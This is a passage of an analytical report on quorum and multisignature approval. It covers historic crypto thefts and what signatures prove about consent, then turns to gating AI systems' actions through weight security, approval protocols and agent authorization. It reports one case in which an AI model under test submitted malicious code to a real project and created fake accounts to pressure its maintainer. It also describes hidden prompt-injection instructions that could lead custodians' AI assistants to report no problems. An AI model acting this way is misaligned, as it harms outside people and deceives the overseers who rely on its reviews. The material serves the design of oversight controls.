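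Mandiant attributed the theft to UNC4736, a North Korean group. Radiant switched from a 3-of-11 rule to 4-of-7 and put a 72-hour delay on changes to its contracts. If each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that attackers control enough signers to approve a transaction is 1.5% under 3-of-11 and 0.02% under 4-of-7. Radiant's extra signers had made a lockout almost impossible, but they had also given the attackers more computers to infect.

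The largest of the three thefts hit Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* gives the loss as $1.46 billion. Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from a wallet for long-term storage to one for daily use. The storage wallet, a Safe, required three signatures and received three valid ones.

Sygnia, a firm that investigated the Bybit theft, found malicious code that came from Safe's infrastructure and no sign of a break-in at Bybit, as DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports. Safe's own team reached the same conclusion and said, in a statement the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a week after the theft, that the attackers had worked through a Safe developer's computer. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security company Trail of Bits published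 on the day of the theft, had reported that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. That guess was wrong, but it was reasonable after WazirX and Radiant.

According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked that developer earlier in February and stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account. They worked during the developer's usual hours so their activity would not stand out. They then altered the program that runs in a customer's browser on the wallet's web page.

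Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the altered program behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the program sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet, while the web page probably still showed the intended one. The substitute gave the attackers control of the code of Bybit's wallet. A careful signer could have spotted one changed field on the hardware wallet, if the model displayed it, but the rest was unreadable data. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January, so even that field might not have alarmed anyone.

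The first reports suggested an incomplete remedy. Even if Bybit had given every signer a new laptop used only for signing, the same web page would still have deceived them all. A second check that did not depend on Safe's website would have guarded against both a compromised laptop and a compromised web page.

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers in the Lazarus network who are also called TraderTraitor. Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced its credentials and added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it. Bybit kept paying withdrawals and replaced the missing ether with loans and purchases.

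### Approvals that did not expire

Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, lost its customers' money on 1 April 2026 because two people had already signed the transactions that gave it away. A Security Council controlled Drift's settings under a 2-of-5 rule. Because the time lock was gone, any two members' signatures took effect immediately.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes. For people who sign offline, Solana offers a "durable nonce", which keeps a signed transaction valid until someone changes a value stored on the blockchain. (It is unrelated to the secret nonces in Schnorr signatures.) BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that durable nonces let the attackers collect approvals and choose later when to use them. A member who changed their mind could not simply withdraw a signature.

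The attackers had approvals from two council members by 23 March. Drift replaced a member of the council on 27 March, which invalidated those approvals, but the attackers seem to have obtained two new ones by 30 March. BlockSec suggests that the replacement may even have helped them, because council members expect unfamiliar administrative requests when membership changes.

This resembles the theft of key shares over a long period, and the change of council worked like a refresh that came too early. Making approvals expire can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each of five members has a 2% chance per week of being fooled into signing something harmful. If approvals last only for the week in which a member signs, the attackers need to fool two members in the same week, and they have about a 9.5% chance of doing so at some point in half a year. If approvals never expire, the attackers can keep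 the first and wait for a second, and their chance rises to 68%. The DNS root's 21-day limit on signatures guards against the same danger, and an expiry date in the custodians' approvals would too.

The attackers began preparing long before they obtained the signatures. Range, a company that sells blockchain security tools, says that intermediaries posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at conferences in autumn 2025 and cultivated them for six months. The intermediaries were not North Korean, and they had detailed professional histories that stood up to checking. Investigators at TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), describe the result as council members "pre-signing hidden authorizations".

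Once in control, the attackers made Drift accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, loosened its withdrawal limits and withdrew real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes. They had taken over at about 16:05 UTC, and Drift paused the service at 18:31. A time lock of a few hours would therefore have given Drift enough time to stop them only if someone had been watching the queue.

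BlockSec calculated the loss at $285.3 million two days after the theft, and Drift (2026) later put it at $295.4 million. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) says early suspicion fell on UNC4736, the group Mandiant had blamed for the Radiant theft. SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update* (2026) reports that by June Mandiant had attributed the attack to a group it labels UNC6862. Drift says this group also has links to North Korea.

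For its relaunch, Drift planned to restore time locks, send alerts about pending changes, give signers dedicated devices and remove durable nonces. Its customers received tokens that entitle them to a share of future revenue and of money from outside backers. *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million* (Stone, 2026) reports that in October those tokens were paying out about one cent per dollar lost.

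### A faulty rule

Owners of Ethereum multisignature wallets supplied by the software company Parity lost money without anyone stealing a key or deceiving a signer. To save on fees, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program to enforce their rules. The program's set-up function, which recorded a wallet's owners and threshold, should have worked only once, when the wallet was created, but anyone could run it again later.

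On 19 July 2017 an attacker used the flaw to become the owner of three wallets and took about 153,000 ether, then worth about $30 million. Once the flaw was public, a group of volunteers used it to empty the other vulnerable wallets before thieves could, and later returned the money to its owners. Parity released a corrected program the day after the theft.

The corrected program was itself a kind of wallet, and nobody had run the set-up function to give it an owner. On 6 November a user who claimed to be experimenting became its owner and then deleted it. The 587 wallets that relied on the program stopped working, and 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million at the time, became permanently stuck. Parity acknowledged in its post-mortem that in August an outside contributor had recommended running the set-up function. The company had considered this a convenience and left it for a later update.

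The Ethereum community considered changing the blockchain's rules to release the money but did not. The owners therefore still have their keys, but their signatures have no effect. A 1-of-5 wallet and a 5-of-5 wallet failed in the same way because the same shared program enforced the signing rules for both.

### Where the mathematics held

| Case | Rule | Approximate loss | Did valid signatures meet the rule? | Control most likely to have helped |
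|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, July 2017 | Set by each owner | $30 million | No, the attacker replaced the owners | Better review of the shared program |
| Parity, November 2017 | Set by each owner | $150 million, frozen | No, nobody had to sign | A shared program that nobody could delete |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | $622 million | Yes | A limit on keys per organisation, and alerts |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2-of-5 | $100 million | Yes | Keys in separate hands |
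| Multichain, 2023 | Threshold signature | $125 million | Apparently | Shares on separately owned servers |
| WazirX, 2024 | 4-of-6 | $235 million | Yes | An independent check of the transaction |
| Radiant, 2024 | 3-of-11 | $50 million | Yes | An independent check, and a time lock |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three signatures | $1.46 billion | Yes | An independent check, and a time lock |
| Drift, 2026 | 2-of-5 | $285 to $295 million | Yes | A time lock, and approvals that expire |

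Nobody has shown that the mathematics failed in any of these cases. Valid signatures appear to have satisfied the quorum rule in seven of the nine, which together cost about $2.9 billion. Both of Parity's losses came from ordinary programming errors. Faulty cryptographic software and HSMs can also defeat a quorum, but attackers have seldom needed to exploit such faults.

A higher threshold would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. At Harmony and Drift, two keys were too few for the sums involved, and requiring four would have made the attacks considerably harder. At Bybit, every signer used the same web page, so the attackers would probably have collected five signatures if the wallet had required five. Ronin falls between these cases, since a threshold of eight would have required an attacker to get three validators beyond the five that could be reached through Sky Mavis's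 systems.

At WazirX, Radiant, Bybit and Drift, the signers approved a change in who controlled the wallet or the service, not a large payment. The thieves could then move the money without further approval from the signers. Limits on payment size give little protection against this, because a new owner can remove them, as Drift's attackers did. This supports SEAL's advice to give upgrades the highest threshold and the longest delay, and the same should apply to changes to the quorum rule. For the five custodians, a request to add a signing key or update the program that checks approvals could be more dangerous than a request to release a particular model, even though it looks like maintenance.

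The Wilson Center suggests that simulating the transaction before signing would have made the Bybit theft less likely, but Radiant's signers ran a simulation and were reassured by it, because it showed the effects of the transaction they meant to sign, not the one that reached their wallets. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends a stricter check, in which signers compute the transaction's hash on a separate computer and compare it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. This would probably have exposed the substitution in both cases, if the second computer was not compromised and the signers made the comparison every time.

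Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares transactions with a fixed policy. They also point out that the attackers sent the signed Bybit transaction to the blockchain themselves, and the wallet accepted it because it had enough signatures. A policy service could have stopped the transaction only if the wallet had also required the service's approval. WazirX had such an arrangement with Liminal, which was supposed to check transactions before signing them, but WazirX still lost its money. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but according to Communications of the ACM, monitoring a developer's computer at Safe was probably outside its scope.

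Giving key holders less power may be more reliable than asking them to be more vigilant. Bybit used its storage wallet mostly for simple transfers, but the wallet could run any other program's code with full authority over the funds. Rivas and colleagues argue that a contract limited to transfers could have shown signers a readable message and would not have contained the function the attackers abused. A time lock on changes of control would also have given all four groups a chance to cancel. Bybit's staff realised something was wrong once the money had moved, so a day's delay might have saved the money if the wallet had announced the pending change.

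### Failures that nobody sees

The cases above are famous because the losses were large and the transactions were public. If two bank employees defeat a dual-authorization rule, the bank may tell only its regulator, and a government that loses control of a signing key may tell nobody. Successful defences are just as hard to see. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance, the world's largest exchange, disclosed the 57 North Korean break-in attempts it had stopped in 2026 only after another had succeeded. Trail of Bits says that most of its clients decline to publish its assessments of their weaknesses, so outsiders cannot judge how well such assessments work.

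The known cases are also unusually large. The Wilson Center counts 47 North Korean cryptocurrency thefts in 2024, worth $1.34 billion, or an average of about $29 million. WazirX lost eight times that average. Many of the smaller thefts probably did not involve a quorum, and nobody knows how many quorums were attacked without success. These cases are therefore not enough to determine how often a 3-of-5 rule fails, or whether quorums fail more often than single keys.

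On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than four times the loss at Bybit. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Binance's own systems signed every transaction and that the thieves stole no keys. The money was in wallets that exchanges set up to pay customers without a person's approval. The record of deceived quorums is not an argument for removing people, because Bybit's three signers could have noticed something wrong, while a system that pays automatically gives no one that chance.

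Blockchain records prove which keys signed a transaction but not how an attacker obtained the signatures. Explanations of that usually come from companies with money and reputations at stake. The explanations for Ronin and Bybit are fairly reliable, because Sky Mavis admitted its own mistakes and Safe confirmed Sygnia's finding, which implicated Safe. But WazirX and Liminal still disagree about which computers were compromised, and most of what is known about Multichain comes from staff who had lost access to its servers.

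Approvals for AI models would leave even less evidence unless someone designed the system to record it. Ronin learned of its theft from a customer who was missing money. If an attacker used three of the custodians' keys to start a model secretly, no customer would lose money and report it. The enforcement point would need to report every approval it accepts to someone outside the group, who could ask each custodian whether they had meant to approve.

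## What does a valid quorum signature prove about human consent?

A valid quorum signature proves that someone used enough of the group's keys or shares to sign a particular message. If the five custodians sign separately, three valid signatures show that whoever made them could use three of the listed private keys. A threshold signature proves only that someone used the group's private key. The verifier has to trust that this took three shares, because a dealer who kept a copy of the key could have made the same signature alone.

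A valid signature proves that a private key was present in a computer when the computer calculated the signature, but it doesn't prove what any person did or intended. Schneier (2000) made this objection in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, when governments were starting to give digital signatures legal force. He thought it a small step to assume that the owner had entered the key, and a much larger one to assume that the owner intended to sign that particular document.

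Before concluding that three custodians decided to release a model, a court would need evidence of six further things.

| What has to be true | Evidence that can support it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian controlled the key | Device attestation | Who had the device |
| A person was present | A touch, PIN or fingerprint check | Which person it was |
| That person saw the true content | A trusted display | Whether the content made sense to them |
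| They understood it | A readable transaction format | Who wrote the description, and whether anyone read it |
| They were free to refuse | A separate channel, expiry, and past refusals | Threats and pressure outside the system |
| They judged independently | Separate information and written reasons | Shared employers, advisers or AI models |

### Was the key holder there?

WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, provides evidence for the first two steps. Its latest version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). An authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key, holds the private key. When it creates a key, it can also sign an attestation that identifies the type of device and the new public key. The custodians could therefore accept only keys from approved hardware. A separate flag shows whether the key can be copied to the owner's other devices, as synced passkeys are. Many authenticators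 also count their signatures. If the count fails to rise, someone may have cloned the device, or it may be malfunctioning.

Two more flags describe the human. The user-presence flag means someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. The user-verification flag means the device also checked something like a PIN or a fingerprint. The signature covers both flags, so nobody can alter them afterwards, but they are only as reliable as the device that sets them. They also don't identify anyone. W3C points out that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. Three deputies at the regulator who shared a security key would look like a single user.

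W3C's WebAuthn standard defines user consent as agreeing to what one is asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt, but no flag records whether the user did so. The standard still describes a signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user consented to a specific transaction, which is more than a touch or a PIN can establish. The authenticator receives only a hash of the data from the browser and does not examine the contents. An ordinary USB security key also has no screen, so the attached computer or phone displays the prompt, and a custodian who approves a release with such a key is blind signing.

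### What did the signer see?

A valid signature does not prove that the signer saw the message that was signed. Engineers call this missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign". Schneier warned that a rogue program could display one message and sign another, even if the key were in a secure module, because the module would still depend on the untrusted computer for its input and output. In 2025, Bybit's signers were shown one transaction and signed another.

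The problem remains even if every computer is honest. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, observe that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. If F_S is everything the signer's system does to turn a document into an image, and F_V is what the verifier's system does, the requirement is

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc),

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". This has to hold for every verifier, on any system, at any time after the signing. A signature guarantees only that both sides start with the same doc.

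In *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) found that many popular file formats did not meet this requirement. For example, a document could show one text before a certain date and another after it. The file itself did not change, so the signature stayed valid. They imagined an employee whose expense form shows modest amounts to the manager who approves it and larger ones to the office that pays.

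One remedy is to allow only simple formats. Austria's rules on electronic signatures, which Kain and colleagues cite, excluded formats with "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities". Another proposal was to sign the viewing program together with the document. But the viewing program runs on an operating system and draws on a screen, and the signer has only the computer's own report that it ran the signed program. Cryptography can authenticate the statement "the screen showed this page", but everyone still has to trust the device that produced the statement, so the problem has no purely cryptographic solution.

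Schneier proposed a small trusted computer with its own screen and keyboard, much like today's hardware wallets. He acknowledged that security would then depend on that computer's hardware and software instead of the mathematics.

A trusted screen gives the custodians only limited help, because nobody can read a terabyte of model weights. They can read the digest, the names of the data centres and the expiry date, but reading the digest doesn't tell them whether it belongs to the model that the evaluator tested. To check, each custodian could get the digest directly from the evaluator and compare it with the one on the screen, much as IANA confirms the hash of Verisign's request by telephone.

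### Making the request readable

Ledger's *The evolution of clear signing* likewise says of payments that a trusted display prevents tampering but does not make the data understandable. Many Ethereum transactions call a program, and their raw data is a string of codes and numbers. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that users who cannot see the details are trusting their workstation to send an honest transaction to the hardware wallet. An earlier standard, EIP-712, let applications present labelled fields, which Trail of Bits considers progress but not enough.

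The draft standard *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a file that specifies how a wallet should display each request. The wallet first checks that the file applies to this program on this blockchain. It then finds the function that the transaction calls, extracts the fields and formats each one. If a token has six decimal places, the wallet shows 2,500,000 as 2.5. It can also replace a long address with a familiar name, so the signer might read "Send 2.5 USDT to Alice".

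The readable sentence depends on information from outside the transaction, which attackers can falsify. An attacker can name a worthless token USDT, or could put the word "to" and a well-known person's name in a token's name, so that the sentence seems to name a different recipient. Castillo and colleagues require wallets to warn users when the wallet cannot verify this information, and recommend displaying full addresses next to names. They also expect attackers to target the registries that hold the description files, and suggest that several parties sign off on changes, in which case one quorum would control the descriptions that another quorum reads.

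They expect application developers to write the descriptions, since developers know their own programs best. With a model release, this would create a conflict of interest, because the developer asking for the release would also write the summary that the other custodians approve. The evaluator or the regulator should write it instead.

### Could the signer have refused?

A custodian who signs under threat produces the same signature as one who signs willingly, but system designers can make refusal easier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes a method in which an AI agent pauses its work while the user receives the request on a separate, trusted device. Using a separate device makes it harder for one intruder to control both the request and its display. It may also let a custodian decline in private, though not if their manager is standing beside them.

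Consent should also be current when the action happens, which Drift's non-expiring approvals did not ensure. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells identity and payment services, proposes approvals that are tied to the hash of one exact transaction, expire quickly and work only once. South suggests limiting how many times a credential works, because an order to revoke it may arrive late. These limits stop anyone from reusing an old approval for a new purpose, but the custodians still need a way to cancel an approval before it expires.

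A history of custodians refusing requests without reprisals is better evidence that they sign freely than any feature of the signing system. But a custodian who has approved every request may have received only good ones. To test whether custodians would refuse a bad request, the group could occasionally circulate one, after arranging for the enforcement point to ignore it even if enough custodians sign it.

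Independent judgment is even harder to document. Three custodians who read the same misleading report can each sign in good faith. If the software shows that two colleagues have already approved, the third custodian may assume they checked the details. The software could hide the running count, and each custodian could write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's.

### When the signers are not the decision-makers

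An organisation's approval rule can differ from its signing threshold. Tacl and colleagues give the example of a company that requires two officers to approve a transfer, while a different threshold applies to the machines that sign it. The officers may hold no key shares, and the people who run the machines may lack the authority to approve a payment.

Suppose the regulator's board needs at least five of its nine members to approve a release. The regulator's key is split among three servers, any two of which can sign, and they do so automatically when a database records that the vote has passed. Someone who can edit the database can then obtain the regulator's signature without a vote and without stealing a share. If two servers fail, the board cannot obtain a signature even with a unanimous vote.

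Tacl and colleagues conclude that a valid transaction needs both the organisation's quorum and the cryptographic one. Their paper promotes a product, but the distinction is sound. The regulator could connect the two by having board members sign the request with their own keys and having each server check for five valid signatures on the same digest before it uses its share. Someone would then have to keep the list of board members current, because the servers would accept a former member's signature until that member's key was removed.

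### When software reads or signs

Many key holders will want an AI assistant to help with long technical documents. If the assistant summarises an evaluation, the key holder is judging the summary. If the key holder approves whatever the assistant recommends, the assistant in effect makes the decision, and the user-presence flag records only that a person touched a device. If the assistant can use the key itself, there may be no person involved.

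South notes that agents commonly act in ways that services cannot distinguish from the user's own actions, and recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes replacing WebAuthn's two flags with a pair designed for agents. One means that the agent acted within a mandate a person had signed, and the other means that a person approved this specific action, which they can do on a separate device. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, but the custodians could adopt the distinction and count only signatures with a person's approval. The flag would still not show whether that person had relied on an assistant's summary.

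Several custodians may also use the same model. Suppose each custodian follows an assistant's advice, and each assistant has a 5% chance of missing a serious problem in a release request. As with stolen keys, the chance that at least three of the five miss it is 0.12% if their errors are independent and 5% if they all make the same mistakes. If two custodians share a model and the other three use independent assistants, the chance is about 0.7%. Therefore, no model should advise more than two custodians, the same limit as for device vendors.

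An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately. Ganesan explains that any text an agent reads can contain instructions that steer it. Because the custodians all receive the same release documents, one hidden instruction to report no problems could reach every assistant. Using different models reduces this risk but may not remove it, since the same instruction may work on several models. The developer's own model would be an especially poor adviser on the developer's request.

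### Approval fatigue

People who approve many similar requests may stop reading them. The best recent measurements are in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

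The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better agents could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less. Without a measure of the code's quality over time, the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

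Surveys and incident reports provide more direct evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who did not. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31.

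None of these people were members of a quorum, and most of their decisions mattered far less than the release of a powerful model. A custodian who receives four requests a year has less reason to become numb to them than a programmer who receives hundreds in a day. But a quorum does not solve the problem if all its members become less attentive together. If each custodian independently notices a harmful request 90% of the time, the chance that at least three of the five miss it is 0.9%. If habit lowers each person's rate to 60%, the chance rises to 32%.

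Sending people fewer and clearer requests is the most promising remedy. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported an 84% drop in approval prompts when its coding agent could act freely inside a restricted environment. The paper found that most approval prompts use the least informative form, a raw command on a single line. Custodians could also settle routine matters by rule, provided the rule itself is carefully reviewed. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

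### Does imperfect evidence still count?

In *Re: Schneier*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Wayner (2000) objected that pen-and-ink signatures would also fail Schneier's test. People forge them, trace them and replace pages in signed contracts, yet the law accepts even an X if the signer intended to be bound by it. Schneier acknowledged that digital signatures are useful when the sums are small or when the parties' relationship provides the assurance that the signature lacks.

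Wayner was right that a signature can be useful without being conclusive. To fake three custodians' approvals, an attacker has to steal each custodian's key or deceive the custodian, and each extra check adds work and another chance of getting caught. But the comparison with paper understates how easily digital deception spreads. A forger has to imitate each handwritten signature separately, whereas one altered web page deceived all of Bybit's signers.

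Signatures also create responsibility, at least when they identify who signed. A custodian who will have to explain an approval has a reason to read the request first. The group could agree in advance that members answer for whatever their keys sign unless they promptly report a theft or a mistake. This rule would be unfair to someone whose equipment gave them no way to notice they were being deceived, so the group should adopt it only after giving members trusted displays and readable requests.

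The outsider who asks each custodian whether they meant to approve could also ask why. A custodian who signed without reading the request would struggle to answer. If the outsider calls during a time lock, the group can still cancel the release.

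## Which actions by AI systems could a quorum actually gate?

A quorum can block an action by an AI system only if the action requires a key that the quorum controls, and neither the AI system nor any single custodian can tamper with the mechanism that enforces this requirement. If either could disable it, the signatures would record approval but not prevent unapproved actions.

### Testing six candidates

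Decrypting a model's weights requires a key, but encryption stops protecting them once a readable copy exists, and a computer must hold readable weights in memory to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends using a sealed area of the hardware that creates the decryption key and never releases it. This area runs only audited, signed code, which can output the model's answers but not its weights or the key. No custodian would then hold the key, but a quorum could control which code gets signed. When the report was published, the versions of this technology available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

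Protection also has to start during training. A developer that trains a model on ordinary servers has readable weights before anyone encrypts them, and it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

A signature can gate a model's deployment only if the servers refuse to load unsigned files and nobody can take the weights elsewhere. In the custodians' case, the cloud operator administers the servers and could disable the check without the other four. To meet the test, the servers would need hardware that the operator cannot reconfigure alone. Some proposals extend this idea to licences for the chips themselves.

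A very large training run requires chips, electricity and expertise but no secret, so a quorum could gate one only if the data centre's scheduling software or chips required a signed permit. The developer might then split the run into parts too small to need a permit, or train somewhere else. RAND points out in a later report that a company can keep weights on secured servers, while the insights behind its methods spread through code, documents and conversations. Cryptographic keys cannot restrict the use of insights that engineers remember.

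Safety settings include the filters that block dangerous requests and the monitoring that reports them. Servers can reject unsigned changes to these settings just as they reject unsigned models, but the custodians would have to close every other route to the same change. RAND warns about "force submit" features, which let an engineer skip code review, and about people editing files directly. As with releases and withdrawals, loosening a filter should need a higher threshold than tightening one.

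Payments from a multisignature account fit the test best. The bank or blockchain that checks the signatures is independent of the AI system and usually of the custodians too. Signers can still approve the wrong payment, as Bybit's did, and the signature requirement does not cover money that an agent already controls in another account.

Physical systems vary more in how well a quorum can gate them. A drone or a chemical plant's control system can reject orders that lack three valid signatures, if its maker builds in the check. But a technician may be able to replace the controller or open a valve by hand, so an AI system that can deceive the technician does not need the signatures. An emergency stop should not need a quorum.

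### Actions that need no key

A quorum cannot gate persuasion, because no key controls it. An AI system that can talk to people can lie to them, flatter them or offer them money, and those people may include custodians. A quorum also has little control over what a system does with access it already has. An agent allowed to send email can send a harmful message, and one allowed to edit a company's code can add a flaw to it.

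In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful models, was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that during this work, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. The model needed no new permission because the test already gave it internet access. A quorum could have decided beforehand whether to allow that access, but approving every message the model sent would have been impractical.

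### Two approvals inside one company

The approvals that RAND recommends and Anthropic has described for protecting weights come mainly from a developer's own staff. RAND sorts security measures into five levels. Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of the full weights. It also requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code.

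Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. It adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Level 5 forbids any system for retrieving a lost key, which rules out backups, a use that suits secret sharing well. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024.

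The number of eligible approvers matters as much as the number of approvals. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If any two of them could approve a copy, that would be a 2-of-20 rule, and with the earlier 5% figure an attacker would have a 26% chance of controlling enough people. If one of the two must be a particular executive, the chance falls to

0.05 × (1 − 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 0.031,

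or 3.1%. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number was very small.

RAND also suggests limiting how much data researchers can take out of the secure system, which has a similar effect to a threshold. A researcher with an allowance of 1 GB a month would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Fifty colluding researchers, the maximum in RAND's example, would need 20 months. But a compressed or partial copy could also be dangerous, so RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller, which would let fifty people finish within two months.

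Anthropic described its own version of these controls in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic called two-party authorization an established practice among security-conscious organisations and listed it among more than 100 controls. It had also introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights.

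Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers. It also used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If a developer's model reviews changes to the program that checks approvals, the model has some influence over how approvals are enforced.

Requiring two colleagues to approve an action protects well against one stolen laptop or one dishonest employee. But they have the same employer, and the same administrators can usually reset their accounts or register new security keys. Their chief executive can also tell both of them to approve. This matters less for preventing theft, since the company wants to keep its weights. The five custodians, however, aim to block a release that the company itself may want, so they need approvals from people it does not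 employ.

### An approval that a server can check

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for having several people approve an AI agent's high-risk action. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard. Each approver uses ordinary WebAuthn to sign the hash of one exact action. A policy lists who may approve, their roles, how many must approve and how quickly. The server that would carry out the action refuses if any check fails or if anything is missing or unreadable.

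To release a model this way, the custodians could approve a message that also includes digests of the model's safety settings and the code that runs it. Their policy would name five people, one from each custodian, and require three of them to approve. The server would then apply the following checks.

| Check | Example of what the server would reject |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid, and each signer's device checked a PIN or fingerprint | A package with one forged signature, even if three others are valid |
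| Every signature covers the same action and the current policy | An approval of last month's model, or one given under an old list of approvers |
| Every signer is on the list in the stated role | A genuine signature from an official who is not on the list |
| The signers are different people, and none of them made the request | The developer's representative approving their own request |
| The signers' keys are different | One security key registered under two names |
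| At least three people have signed | Two approvals, however senior the signers |
| The signatures fall within the time limit | A third approval that arrives a month after the first |

The server must get the policy and the approvers' keys from a trusted source, not from whoever submits the approvals. Otherwise an attacker could submit signatures from three accomplices along with a policy that lists them as the approvers.

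The custodians would still have to choose the policy carefully, because these checks ignore which organisation each approver belongs to. If the regulator put three officials on the list, those three could approve a release without anyone else. And if the developer's only listed person submits the request, that person cannot approve it, so the rule becomes 3-of-4. With the 5% figures, this raises the chance of a lockout from 0.12% to 1.4%, so the developer should have someone who is not on the list submit requests.

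Schrock's default allows 15 minutes between the first signature and the last. If each custodian takes an hour on average to respond, as in the earlier model, the chance of getting two more signatures in that time is 21%. A limit of two days would suit institutions in different countries better, but it gives an attacker more time to target the remaining signers. The check relies on the times stated in the approvals, which can be false, so the server also needs a reliable clock to enforce the expiry date.

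The policy can also require a fixed order, so that the evaluator signs before the regulator. In earlier drafts, each person signed a reference to the previous person's unsigned form, so someone could prepare all the forms in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. Since September 2026, the reference has covered the previous person's completed approval, including the signature. This shows that the regulator signed after the evaluator, but not that the regulator read the evaluation. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a fixed order also raises the chance of a lockout to 14.3%. The server accepts only the first three people on the list, plus any who follow them in order, so one absence among those three blocks the release.

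An approver can also sign a refusal, which gives a custodian evidence of dissent that a missing signature does not. Schrock lets the server's owner decide how much a refusal counts when three others have approved. The format does not prevent collusion or coercion, or stop one person from registering under several identities. No one has formally proved the new ordering method secure, and the three programs that test it come from the same team.

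Even a perfect approval does not guarantee that the server does what the custodians approved. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, whether a policy permits its request, and what it then did, and describes the link between the permitted request and the executed action as an open problem. For example, the server might check the digest of the model's files and then read the files from disk again to load them. Someone could replace the files between the two reads, so the server should compute the digest from the same data it loads into memory.

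### Passing an approval from agent to agent

Agents often hand tasks to other agents, and the last one in the chain may have no evidence that a person authorized the work. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that travels with the task and records who authorized it and what they authorized. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the whole chain. The token does not enforce anything, so a server still has to decide whether an action fits what the person authorized. In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry does not prove which agent was responsible.

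Dalugoda plans to add m-of-n approval to HDP in version 0.2. Until then, several people can approve in sequence, each issuing a token that refers to the previous one. Three custodians could authorize a release this way, but the same kind of reference also marks a token that replaces an earlier one, possibly with wider permissions. The server itself would have to check that all three tokens describe the same release and come from different people. EP-QUORUM already includes those checks, so HDP seems more useful for a later step, in which an agent installs the approved model and must show each data centre that it has permission.

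### How many decisions can people make?

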